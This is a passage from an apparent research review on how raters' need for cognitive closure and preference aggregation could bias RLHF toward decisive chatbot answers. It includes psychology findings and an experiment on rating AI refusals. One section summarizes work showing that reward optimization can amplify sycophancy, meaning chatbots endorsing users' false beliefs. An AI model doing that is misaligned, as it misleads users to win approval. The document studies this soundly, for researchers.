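Borda count also differs from the average strength of people's preferences. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a decisive answer by 0.6, and the other 20% prefer the hedged answer by 3, perhaps because confident mistakes have harmed them badly. On average, raters prefer the hedged answer by 0.12, but the decisive answer wins about 53% of comparisons and so gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which a college-admissions chatbot stops mentioning a grant for low-income students because most of its raters are wealthy and find the information slightly annoying.

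The two rankings agree if hidden context adds independent, similarly distributed noise to each answer. Need for closure doesn't meet this condition, because it makes a rater favor all decisive answers together. The rankings may still agree if need for closure is spread symmetrically around the pool's average, since the more popular answer in any pair is then also the one the average rater prefers. They are more likely to disagree in a lopsided pool, such as one with a small group of raters who feel very strongly.

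The choice of answers to compare can also change the ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count. In one of its examples, two equally common types of rater disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

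In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary ranks first, although the long and short ones have higher average value. A pool split between people who want just "Harrisburg" and people who want a full set of caveats might similarly produce a chatbot that says "Probably Harrisburg," which few of them like best. Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied Borda count to survey answers from 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle. The top-ranked option was only the second or third choice of every political group.

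Small differences between pools matter more when developers reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote before training. For the pool that prefers the decisive answer 54% of the time, a majority vote picks that answer about 56% of the time with three raters per pair and more than three quarters of the time with 101. Few projects collect close to 101 judgments per pair, so this is mostly a concern for very large pools.

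Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that hidden context can have a large effect in real data. In Anthropic's HH dataset, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, which probably affect their judgments far more than their personalities do.

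They then trained a version of the reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one variant, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use this method to detect that a hidden factor affects choices between decisive and hedged answers, but not to identify that factor as need for closure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general limit on pairwise choices, which can't by themselves reveal the mix of preferences among raters who differ. Researchers need rankings of at least three answers for that.

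### When optimization amplifies a small preference

When developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, they add a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Under ideal training, a reward gap between two answers multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the higher-scoring one rather than the other by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The same gap therefore changes the odds more when the penalty is weaker.

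*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses this formula to study temporary states such as distress, but it applies equally to traits. In the paper's example, raters make 20% of their judgments under conditions that shift their preferences by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference from 50% to 53% and adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

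Suppose the chatbot in the worked example originally gives the decisive and hedged answers equally often. With a = 0.05 and a penalty strength of 1, the formula implies that it gives the decisive answer 49% of the time after training on the low-closure pool and 54% after training on the high-closure pool, the same rates at which each pool's raters prefer it. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the figures are 38% and 82%. If a is 0.5 instead, the weaker penalty makes the chatbot decisive over 99% of the time whether the pool's mean is 0 or +0.5, so the pool's makeup makes almost no difference. These figures assume ideal training and only two possible answers, so real effects could be much smaller.

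Training does not always amplify a behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when it does, using the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs as their example. Their results imply that light training makes a chatbot more decisive if its decisive answers get higher rewards on average than its hedged ones. The change is small if the chatbot already gives nearly all its answers in one style.

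Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten decisive answers are correct and beat the hedged answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is wrong and wins only 1% of the time. The decisive answers then have a slightly lower average reward than the hedged one, because the wrong answer scores so badly. Very light training would make the chatbot a little less decisive, but heavier training would make it more decisive, because it would learn to give the correct decisive answers and avoid the wrong one. That would be a good result if the chatbot could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

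Shapira and colleagues used existing reward models to test their prediction about agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. The same test with 64 decisive and 64 hedged answers to each question would show whether a reward model gives decisive answers higher rewards, but not whether raters' need for closure is the reason.

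### Measurement error and sample size

Measurement error in the questionnaire makes g look smaller than it is. *Regression dilution bias* explains that, in a simple linear model, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by the questionnaire's reliability. This assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to people's choices. The result is approximately right for the formula here when scores are in their original units. If researchers standardize the observed scores, as they usually do, the true slope is multiplied by the square root of the reliability instead.

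A true g of 0.2 would appear as about 0.19 if measured with the fifteen-item closure scale, which had a reliability of 0.87, and as 0.15 with the three-item ambiguity facet, whose reliability was 0.56 in the Polish sample. Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the reliability, and *Reflection on modern methods* covers how many people they need to measure more than once to estimate it. But the correction increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate, so it doesn't make up for too small a sample.

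The number of raters a study needs also depends on how many pairs each one judges. If n raters each judge m matched pairs that differ by 1 in decisiveness, the variance of the estimate of g is approximately:

(t² + 1/(m·p(1 − p))) / n

Here p is how often raters pick the decisive answer, and t² is how much their taste for decisiveness varies for reasons unrelated to need for closure. The other term in the brackets is the noise from judging each rater's taste by only m choices.

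If m is 50, t² is 0.25 and p is about 0.6, the noise term is 1/12, or 0.083, and the sum in brackets is 0.333. To have an 80% chance of detecting g at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 7.84 × 0.333 / g² raters. This is about 65 raters if g is 0.2, and four times as many, about 260, if g is half that size.

| Pairs per rater | Raters needed if g = 0.2 | Raters needed if g = 0.1 |
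|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 130 | 520 |
| 50 | 65 | 260 |
| 200 | 53 | 210 |

The first few dozen pairs per rater greatly reduce the number of raters needed, but adding more after that hardly reduces it further. *Power contours* (2019) examines the same trade-off in eight kinds of psychology and neuroscience experiment. In all of them, the variation within each participant was larger than that between participants, so the number of trials per person mattered. For raters, 50 pairs each is a sensible compromise, especially since people tire.

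The value of t² is a guess. At 0.25, raters with the same need for closure would still differ considerably. With a = 0.5, those one standard deviation below the average taste would pick the decisive answer 50% of the time, and those one standard deviation above would pick it 73% of the time. If g is 0.2, need for closure explains only about 14% of the stable differences between raters. If t² were twice as large, a study with 50 pairs per rater would need about 114 raters instead of 65. Studies of annotators give some idea of the usual size of trait effects, and small effects make the g = 0.1 column safer for planning.

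Questionnaires measure the trait imperfectly, which raises these numbers further. The requirement rises from 65 raters to about 75 with the fifteen-item scale, and to about 116 with the ambiguity facet alone. Testing all five facets separately also requires a stricter significance level to avoid false positives. At the 1% level, a study of the ambiguity facet would need about 170 raters to detect a g of 0.2, and nearly 700 to detect a g of 0.1.

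## Psychology experiments and surveys on closure and judgement

Psychologists began testing how the need for closure affects judgment about a decade before they had a questionnaire to measure it. In the early experiments, they made people want an answer sooner, often through time pressure, and then looked at how they judged a stranger or identified an object. Hardly any of this work, early or recent, involved choosing between a firm text and a hedged one. The closest study is a 2023 survey about caveats in science news, which found only a modest link between the need for closure and a preference for certainty.

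### First impressions

When people read a description of a stranger, the details they read first tend to shape their opinion more than equally informative later ones. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. It should be stronger in people who want closure if they seize on early information and then freeze on the judgement they form from it.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They varied how much time participants had and how much they worried about having their judgment evaluated. Primacy effects were stronger under time pressure and weaker when participants feared evaluation. The experiments also covered ethnic stereotyping and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen), and the researchers predicted the same pattern for both.

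*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) reports three more experiments, which tested whether the result depended on the method. One again used time pressure. The other two asked some participants for one overall judgment of the person and others for separate judgments on several dimensions, on the theory that an overall judgment makes people want a simple, unified picture. To make participants more careful, the researchers told them that a mistake could harm the person being judged, or led them to expect an evaluation. The predicted pattern appeared in all three.

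The effect of asking for an overall judgment is relevant to preference data because pairwise comparisons usually ask for one. Raters who score accuracy, clarity and tone separately might be less hasty than raters who only say which answer is better. This is an extrapolation from how people judge other people, but it would be easy to test.

Fatigue has a similar effect. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, had psychology students play a personnel manager considering a job candidate. Some did this before or after an ordinary class, and others after a long final exam. The students who had just taken the exam showed larger primacy effects and asked to see fewer pages of the candidate's file. The difference in primacy effects disappeared when students expected to account for their judgments.

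The best-replicated finding in this literature is therefore that primacy effects are stronger under a high need for closure. But Kruglanski is an author of all three papers, so they are better evidence that the result holds across methods than that other laboratories can reproduce it. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* extended this kind of result to need for closure as a personality trait.

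Primacy could affect how raters judge a single answer as well as how they compare two answers. "Harrisburg, most likely, though I'm not completely certain" and "I'm not completely certain, but most likely Harrisburg" contain the same hedge, but a rater who forms an opinion from the first few words might like the first version much better. Studies that compare hedged and decisive answers should therefore keep the position of the hedge constant or vary it deliberately.

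### Confidence and information search

People who want closure tend to be surer of their judgments even though they consider fewer possibilities. In *What makes you so sure*, Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987) showed participants close-up photos of parts of ordinary objects, such as a comb, taken from odd angles. To make some participants want closure, they told them that clear-cut opinions are linked to intelligence. To make others wary of closure, they told them that accurate recognition is linked to intelligence. The first group made fewer guesses about each object than a control group, and the second made more. In the paper's other experiments, people were more confident when they had a higher need for structure. Confidence also rose in later experiments that used time pressure, dull tasks or noise to create a need for closure.

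A rater in this condition might mark one answer as "much better" when "slightly better" would be fairer, though this matters little if developers reduce ratings to a binary choice. The bigger problem is that a confident rater has less reason to check whether Harrisburg really was the capital, and so is more likely to miss the error in a confident wrong answer.

The evidence on how much information people look for is less consistent. In another of Mayseless and Kruglanski's experiments, people tried to identify digits that flashed up so briefly they were barely visible, and could view each digit as often as they liked. Those the researchers encouraged to want closure looked the fewest times. But when Roets and Van Hiel gave people a similar task in 2008 and measured their need for closure as a trait, high scorers looked more often than low scorers. High scorers' skin also conducted electricity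 better during the task, a sign of arousal.

Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Uncertainty*, explain such results by arguing that people high in need for closure want certainty, and will work for it if shortcuts don't seem likely to provide it. They describe an experiment in which participants were given 25 reasoning problems and, after the sixth, could stop by pressing a button to declare that they had achieved their goal. People high in need for closure put in less effort and scored worse, unless a high score mattered to them. When the researchers removed the button in a later study, people high in need for closure put in more effort than others and scored better.

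Kruglanski, Peri and Zakai found in 1991 that people with a high need for closure looked for less information if they were already fairly sure of an answer, and for more if they weren't. A rater with a high need for closure might therefore check more sources than average when comparing two plausible answers about an unfamiliar drug, but barely read two answers about a familiar city. Rating interfaces usually let people submit as soon as they have chosen, similar to the version of the reasoning test with the button.

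### Persuasion, trust and extreme opinions

The need for closure can make people either harder or easier to persuade. In a 1993 study by Kruglanski, Webster and Klem, participants discussed a legal case with a partner who disagreed with them. The researchers raised the need for closure with background noise, which made participants more resistant to persuasion if they had enough information to form an opinion beforehand, and more open to it if they didn't. Agreeing with the partner meant giving up an answer in the first case and gaining one in the second.

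This suggests that decisive answers should appeal most to high-closure raters who have no view of their own. Suppose a high-closure rater firmly believes that Philadelphia was still Pennsylvania's capital in 1850. The answer "Harrisburg." flatly contradicts that belief, whereas "Most likely Harrisburg, though I'm not completely certain" allows that the rater could be right, so the rater might well choose the hedged answer.

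People with a high need for closure also seem to make more extreme judgments. In *Perceived group variability and dispositional need for closure*, 160 Israeli teachers filled in the closure questionnaire and judged their professors. The high scorers saw fewer differences among the professors and judged them more extremely. *Trusting others* reports a similar pattern for trust. People with a high need for closure had either high or low trust rather than moderate trust, and their level of trust tended to persist.

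If that extends to chatbots, some high-closure raters could readily accept confident answers while others dismiss them. A study that only compared the averages of high and low scorers could miss this, because the two groups' responses would partly cancel out. Asking raters beforehand how much they trust chatbots would help.

### Conditions that affect everyone

Many of these experiments induced a need for closure in ordinary students, regardless of personality. The table compares the experimental conditions with those of paid rating. The experiments did not study raters, so the right-hand column describes what rating work plausibly involves.

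| Condition | Effect on need for closure | Example from the experiments | Possible equivalent in rating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Raises it | A short time to reach a judgment | Pay per comparison, or a target time for each pair |
| Fatigue | Raises it | A long final exam | The last hour of a shift |
| Noise | Raises it | Noise during the task | A busy office or home |
| Boredom | Raises it | A dull task | The two-hundredth pair of similar answers |
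| Request for an overall judgment | Raises it | One judgment of a person instead of several | "Which answer is better?" |
| Accountability | Lowers it | Having to account for a judgment | Audits, or a written reason for each choice |

Paid raters may experience several of the first five conditions at once, and their accountability probably varies a lot between projects. If a tiring, badly paid project raised everyone's need for closure by the equivalent of half a standard deviation on the trait scale, it would help decisive answers exactly as much as recruiting higher-scoring raters did in the worked example. Balancing the pool on personality would not reverse this effect, and comparing raters with one another would not reveal it. To detect it, researchers would need to have the same people judge matched pairs with and without a deadline.

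Still, time pressure is an imperfect substitute for the trait. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) compared people's scores on the trait with several ways of changing the need for closure, including time pressure and noise. Both the trait and the manipulations affected how much effort people put into tasks of different difficulty, but their effects were not identical. A likely reason is that noise and deadlines not only make people want to stop but also make it harder to think.

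Instructions could reverse the expected effect of need for closure. Szumowska, Kossowska and Roets (2018), in *Motivation to comply with task rules and multitasking performance*, gave participants two tasks on one screen, spotting letters and checking arithmetic, and told them either to do both or to concentrate on one. In the first of three studies, with 203 adults in the final sample, people high in need for closure followed the instructions more closely than others did, but only if they believed that the task measured an important ability rather than that they were testing filler material. In all three studies, people high in need for closure tended to do both tasks when told to, but they tended to concentrate on one when told to in only two of the studies.

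Szumowska and colleagues also describe earlier work by Jaśko and others, in which people high in need for closure took longer to decide and looked at more information when a rule recommended it. A clear rule provides certainty, so if raters are instructed to prefer an honest statement of uncertainty to a confident guess, those who most want closure might apply that rule most strictly, provided they care about the work. The interaction g would then be negative in that project, even if it were positive among people who just pick the answer they like.

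### Science news with and without caveats

In *Understanding public preferences for learning about uncertain science*, Ratcliff, Harvill and Wicke (2023) directly measured how much people like caveats. They surveyed 2,008 American adults, about half of whom had no education beyond high school, and developed questionnaires to measure four separate preferences. Respondents also completed the fifteen-item closure scale.

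| What people want from science news | Average agreement (1 to 5) | Correlation with need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats and limitations included | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| Early findings that may change | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Definite conclusions, with caveats left out | 3.36 | 0.31 |
| Only findings that scientists are sure of | 3.27 | 0.38 |

People high in need for closure wanted more certainty, but they also wanted slightly more caveats. Ratcliff and colleagues suggest that a full account of what scientists don't know may reduce ambiguity for some people, while others prefer a simple conclusion. That is plausible, but it could also be that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. None of the fifteen closure items is reverse-scored, so these people would score high on both questionnaires.

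A choice between an answer with caveats and one without depends on the gap between wanting caveats included and wanting them left out. These correlations imply that someone one standard deviation above average in need for closure scores about 0.27 points higher than average on wanting caveats left out and 0.07 points higher on wanting them included, which moves the gap 0.20 points toward leaving them out. The average person favors including caveats by 0.65 points, so this high-closure person still favors including them by 0.45.

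The correlation between need for closure and the gap between the two preferences is roughly 0.18, so need for closure explains about 3% of the variation in the gap. The figure is approximate because it relies on a correlation between the two preferences that Ratcliff and colleagues estimated with half of the sample. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from the full data, which are public. Taking the difference between the preferences also removes much of the effect of indiscriminate agreement.

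These responses do not show that most people would choose a hedged answer over a decisive one. People give up nothing by saying that they like researchers to explain their limitations, and saying so sounds responsible. Several of the statements about definite conclusions also mention what the reader would lose, such as the uncertain parts of the research. Still, the trait's small effect here suggests that studies of raters should plan for a small effect too.

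Other characteristics predicted these preferences at least as well. The belief that medical questions mostly have one clear answer correlated at 0.42 with wanting caveats left out, and trust in scientific authority correlated at 0.32. People who knew more scientific facts wanted caveats left out less often, with a correlation of −0.16. These are simple correlations that don't adjust for one another, so some of the apparent effect of need for closure may come from beliefs about what kind of questions science can settle. A rater who thinks every question has a definite answer could regard hedging as incompetence without finding uncertainty unpleasant.

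Some evidence suggests that such stated preferences predict how people react to real texts. In an earlier experiment with a shorter version of the scale, mentioning uncertainties in research on COVID-19 vaccines made the source seem less credible only to people with a weak preference for uncertain science. In another experiment, about genetic risk for depression, mentioning uncertainties made the source seem more credible to people with a strong preference for it. If raters resemble these readers, a few questions about how they like to receive information could predict their choices better than a general personality test. The questions would also be much easier to explain to raters.

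### Preferences for similar people

If the need for closure shapes preferences in general, it should also affect choices unrelated to text, such as whom people spend time with. In *Need for cognitive closure predicts preference for similar others and reduced diversity*, Growiec and Szumowska (2026) reported four surveys, each of 101 to 301 students in Poland and the United States. They found that students with a higher need for closure had less varied circles of acquaintances. The pooled coefficient was −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.11), a small effect about as large as the one for the gap in the science-news survey.

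Growiec and Szumowska also ran an experiment with 238 Polish adults from an online panel. Participants listed friends and acquaintances, rated how similar each one was to themselves, and then described either a time when they had felt uncertain or the last thing they watched on a screen. They then rated how much they wanted to spend time with each person. Remembering uncertainty strengthened the preference for people of a similar age, background and so on, but only among participants with an average or high need for closure. Among high scorers who had described something they watched, such similarity made no difference to whom they wanted to see.

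The result supports the idea that need for closure matters most when people feel uncertain. However, the interaction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036) and did not appear in the main analysis of similarity in tastes and lifestyle. If it holds for raters, need for closure might affect their judgements of answers about a worrying lump more than their judgements of answers about state capitals, where it might have little effect. Researchers who used only trivia questions could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that the trait was irrelevant.

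### Advice from uncertain people

Judging a chatbot's answer is more like judging advice than judging a new acquaintance. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people in total received advice before predicting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

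So people may dislike an adviser's lack of confidence without disliking uncertainty in the advice. The hedged answer about Pennsylvania expresses both uncertainty in the advice ("Most likely Harrisburg") and the adviser's lack of confidence ("I'm not completely certain"), and raters might object only to the second. Researchers who find that raters reject hedged answers should check which kind of hedge the answers contained before concluding that raters want false certainty.

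The studies used advice about events that nobody could predict with certainty, so an adviser who claimed to be certain would have looked foolish. The findings may not apply to questions with known answers, such as the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, where an adviser can be certain without looking foolish. The studies also describe people in general, and those with a high need for closure could be an exception.

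### Which question raters want to close

In most of the classic experiments, participants wanted closure on the judgment they had to make, such as whether a job candidate was suitable. A rater has to judge which answer is better, but may not care about the question being answered, such as what the capital of Pennsylvania was, because someone else asked it. A high need for closure could therefore make the rater choose quickly and confidently without making the decisive answer more attractive. The experiments support the prediction that raters will be hasty much more directly than the prediction that they will favor decisive answers.

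Freezing also has less opportunity to affect raters than it had to affect participants in the laboratory. Raters usually judge a pair and move on, so they rarely face new evidence against their first opinion. Freezing could matter more when raters are asked to reconsider after a disagreement, or when they judge a long conversation in which the chatbot corrects itself.

Comparing two answers also requires considering both, and the need for closure may interfere with this. In 1998, Houghton and Kardes gave people information about several competing companies, then told them that one company was changing its strategy. High scorers on the closure scale were more likely than low scorers to revise that company's expected market share without adjusting its rivals' shares, although the shares have to add up to 100%. A rater who spots a flaw in one answer might similarly reject it without checking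 whether the other has the same flaw.

Answer order is the easiest of these problems to handle. The rater in the worked example has log odds of 0.70 of picking the decisive answer. If this rater also favors whichever answer comes first by 0.8 in log odds, they would pick the decisive answer 82% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. Randomizing the order gives an average of 65%, close to the 67% expected without any order effect. If a dataset always put the decisive answer second, the same rater would appear to slightly prefer hedging.

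## Experiments that measured closure and AI answers together

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues appears to be the only published one that measured people's need for closure and then had them rate individual AI answers. Participants never compared two answers side by side, and the experiment included refusals but no hedged answers. It is still the closest available evidence, and its main result counts against the idea that people with a high need for closure especially want a definite answer.

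### The refusal experiment

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants filled in a short closure questionnaire and then read 18 questions, each with one AI response. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and included what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot and whether you should wash chicken before cooking it.

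Each response was a true answer, a false answer or a refusal. To make the true answers, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the benchmark's correct answer and asked for two short sentences. To make the false ones, they then told the models to change some important information while keeping the text believable. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question". Some participants also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

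Five groups of about 120 people saw 18 responses each. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups, one saw refusals with reasons and the other saw refusals without them. The remaining responses in every group were half true and half false.

After each response, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and how confident the AI seemed from 0 to 100%. They also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers, without knowing which were which. At the end, they rated the whole system on 13 items, covering qualities such as competence and trustworthiness.

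The closure score was the average of six items, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.76. At that reliability, measurement error would make an effect look about 13% smaller than it is, which is tolerable. Two of the items, disliking questions with many possible answers and disliking uncertain situations, are fairly close to the experience of reading an uncertain answer. The other four are about routines, relief after making a decision, irritation at a lone dissenter, and discomfort at not knowing why something happened.

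The table shows the main results for people one standard deviation below the average need for closure, at the average, and one standard deviation above it. Each p-value is from a test of whether need for closure changes the difference in that row.

| Difference in average rating (1 to 5 scale) | Low closure | Average | High closure | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: answers minus refusals | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 | 0.649 |
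| Satisfaction: true minus false answers | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Perceived accuracy: true minus false answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| Whole system: never refuses minus refuses | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.011 |

### The preference for an answer over a refusal

Participants' average satisfaction was about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers, and 1.2 for refusals that gave no reason. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so a failure to notice anything wrong doesn't fully explain why they preferred false answers to refusals.

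Nahar and colleagues found that the gap between answers and refusals was practically the same at every level of need for closure, although they had expected it to be larger in people high in the trait. The study was precise enough to detect a large effect. Its published confidence intervals imply that each standard deviation of need for closure changes the gap by between −0.10 and +0.06 points, which is very small compared with the gap of 1.94.

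The rating scale may have hidden some of the effect. Unexplained refusals averaged 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least three quarters of those ratings must have been the lowest possible. Participants who hated refusals couldn't rate them lower than those who merely disliked them. Refusals that were rare and came with a reason averaged 1.9, which left more room for lower ratings, and Nahar and colleagues found no sign that the effect of need for closure on the gap differed between the groups (p = 0.906). But with only 120 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

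People high in need for closure did have a lower opinion of refusals in general. After the session, participants responded to statements such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer". The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.20 between need for closure and negative attitudes toward refusals, the clearest effect of the trait in the study. So what people say about refusals is a poor guide to how they will rate one, and a developer who asked raters about their attitudes could overestimate how much the trait affects their ratings.

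Giving a reason for a refusal mattered more than a person's need for closure. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the increase was smaller (1.24 to 1.41) and not statistically significant. People high in need for closure may also have appreciated the reasons more. On the attitude questions, participants who had seen refusals with reasons were less negative than those who had seen refusals without them, by 0.53 points at high need for closure and 0.14 at low. A reason explains why the AI didn't answer, even though the original question stays open. "Most likely Harrisburg, but two sources disagree" might therefore bother a high-closure rater less than "Most likely Harrisburg, though I'm not completely certain," but this is a guess that would be easy to test.

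### Telling true answers from false ones

Participants high in need for closure still preferred true answers to false ones and rated them as more accurate, but by a smaller margin than participants low in the trait.

The effect is small. The test statistics imply that need for closure explains about 1.4% of the variation between people in the accuracy gap and just under 1% in the satisfaction gap.

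General carelessness would not explain the pattern very well. If high-closure participants had just paid less attention, or used less of the rating scale, all their satisfaction gaps should have been smaller. Their gap between true and false answers was 20% smaller than that of low-closure participants, but their gap between answers and refusals was nearly the same, at 1.93 (confidence interval 1.81 to 2.04) compared with 1.96. A 20% reduction would have made it 1.57.

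A better explanation is that anyone can recognize a refusal immediately, while spotting a false answer takes knowledge or effort. People high in need for closure may accept a plausible answer early and stop looking for problems, as the theory of seizing predicts. They would then resemble the hurried raters discussed earlier, who overlook an answer's quality but still notice its form.

Another possibility is that high-closure participants knew less about these topics, or were more likely to believe the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. Someone who already thinks that spicy food causes ulcers will rate a false answer saying so as accurate, whatever their need for closure. The published analyses of need for closure don't adjust for education or prior knowledge. The data are public and include education, so anyone could check its role.

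### Ratings of the whole system

Among people high in need for closure, those who used the system that never refused rated it 0.41 points higher than others rated the systems that refused (p = 0.003). The difference was not significant at average or low need for closure, and at low need for closure the estimated ratings were higher for the systems that refused.

The refusing systems scored about 3.3 with low-closure participants and 3.2 with high-closure ones, while the never-refusing system scored 3.1 and 3.6. Nahar and colleagues describe this as high-closure people evaluating refusing systems more negatively. The group averages suggest instead that high-closure people weren't noticeably harsher on refusals but were more enthusiastic about a system that always answered, even though half its answers were false.

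This result should worry a developer who relies on overall ratings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because only 121 people used the never-refusing system and no participant used more than one system. It also provides little evidence about pairwise comparisons, where raters judge single answers and usually don't know how often the model that produced them refuses.

### What this implies for pairwise comparisons

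Nobody in the experiment chose between two answers, so turning the ratings into choices requires some assumptions. If an average rater would pick a true answer over a false one 70% of the time, and the log odds of a choice are proportional to the satisfaction gap, then each point of the gap adds about 1.12 to the log odds. The 70% is illustrative, but the comparison between raters doesn't depend much on it.

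| Pair | Low-closure rater | High-closure rater |
|---|---|---|
| True answer beats false answer | 72% | 68% |
| Answer beats refusal | 90% | 90% |

Raters' need for closure should therefore make almost no difference when they compare an answer with a refusal. The earlier worked example used a trait-by-feature interaction, g, of 0.2, which would appear here as a change of about 0.18 points for each standard deviation of the trait, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is only 0.06. A refusal differs from an answer much more than a hedge does, so an effect as large as the example's should have been easier to see here than with hedges.

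The wording of the refusal matters far more than the choice of raters. On the same assumptions, raters would prefer a false answer to a rare, unexplained refusal 88% of the time, but to a rare, explained one only 77% of the time. A developer who wants raters to reward fewer wrong guesses could therefore have the model explain its refusals.

When one answer is true and the other false, a developer would need about one and a half times as many comparisons from high-closure raters as from low-closure raters to establish equally firmly that raters prefer the true answer. This estimate compares individual raters two standard deviations apart in need for closure. Raising a whole pool's need for closure by half a standard deviation would lower the true answer's win rate only from 70% to 69%.

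A weaker preference for truth could also help decisive answers indirectly. Suppose a true but hedged answer competes with a false but decisive one, and every rater gives decisiveness a weight of 0.5, as in the worked example. The false answer would win 39% of the time with a low-closure rater and 44% of the time with a high-closure rater. The gap arises because the high-closure rater gives truth less weight, though it looks like a stronger taste for decisiveness. The distinction affects what a developer should do, because fact-checking would help with a weak preference for truth but not with a taste for firm answers.

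### Reasons to doubt the inference

Rating answers one at a time may differ considerably from comparing them. A participant who reads only that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may never question it, but a rater who also sees an answer saying the opposite knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check. Showing answers in pairs could therefore reduce the difference between high- and low-closure raters, or increase it if high-closure raters are the ones who don't check. The experiment also asked about accuracy throughout, which probably kept participants more alert to errors than raters who are only asked which answer they prefer.

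Nahar and colleagues report 14 tests of whether need for closure interacts with something else, and five have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so it's unlikely that all five are flukes, although several of the tests overlap. The simplest correction for 14 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0036. Even the accuracy result (p = 0.004) narrowly misses it, and the satisfaction result (p = 0.024) misses it by much more.

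The satisfaction result also depends on the analysis. It comes from a model that leaves out refusals and includes all five groups. A second model includes refusals and drops the group that never saw one. In that model, there was no significant evidence that need for closure changed the ratings of true, false and refused responses relative to one another (p = 0.649). The two results don't contradict each other, because the second model has fewer participants and is less focused on the difference between true and false answers. Still, a sizable real effect would ideally have shown up in both.

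The false answers weren't typical of what raters see. They made up half of all the answers, and the researchers had models write them to be believable. A modern chatbot asked whether to wash chicken will usually get it right, so in most real pairs both answers will be true or the errors will be in minor details. A trait that makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood therefore has fewer chances to affect the data. But the errors that remain may be harder to spot than these were.

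The sample is a smaller concern. Most participants used AI tools at least a few times a week, and researchers recruit raters on platforms like Prolific. Professional raters with detailed instructions and time to look things up could still behave differently.

Every answer in the experiment was decisive, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about decisive and hedged answers. Nearly everyone prefers an answer to a refusal, so personality can make little difference to that choice. People may be much closer to indifferent between "Harrisburg." and "Most likely Harrisburg," so even a modest effect of personality could change which one they choose. The null result for refusals makes an effect on hedges less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

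Perceived confidence may matter to people in general. Participants were more satisfied with responses when they thought the AI was confident, with average correlations of 0.64 for true answers and 0.51 for false ones. However, the researchers never varied how confident the answers sounded. People may have thought the AI was confident because its answer agreed with what they already believed, and been satisfied for the same reason.

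### Hedged AI answers in experiments without a trait measure

Several other experiments varied how AI systems express uncertainty, but none appears to have measured need for closure. They can show how people react to hedges on average, which is the weight a in the earlier formula, but not whether that reaction depends on need for closure.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early example, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half had an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

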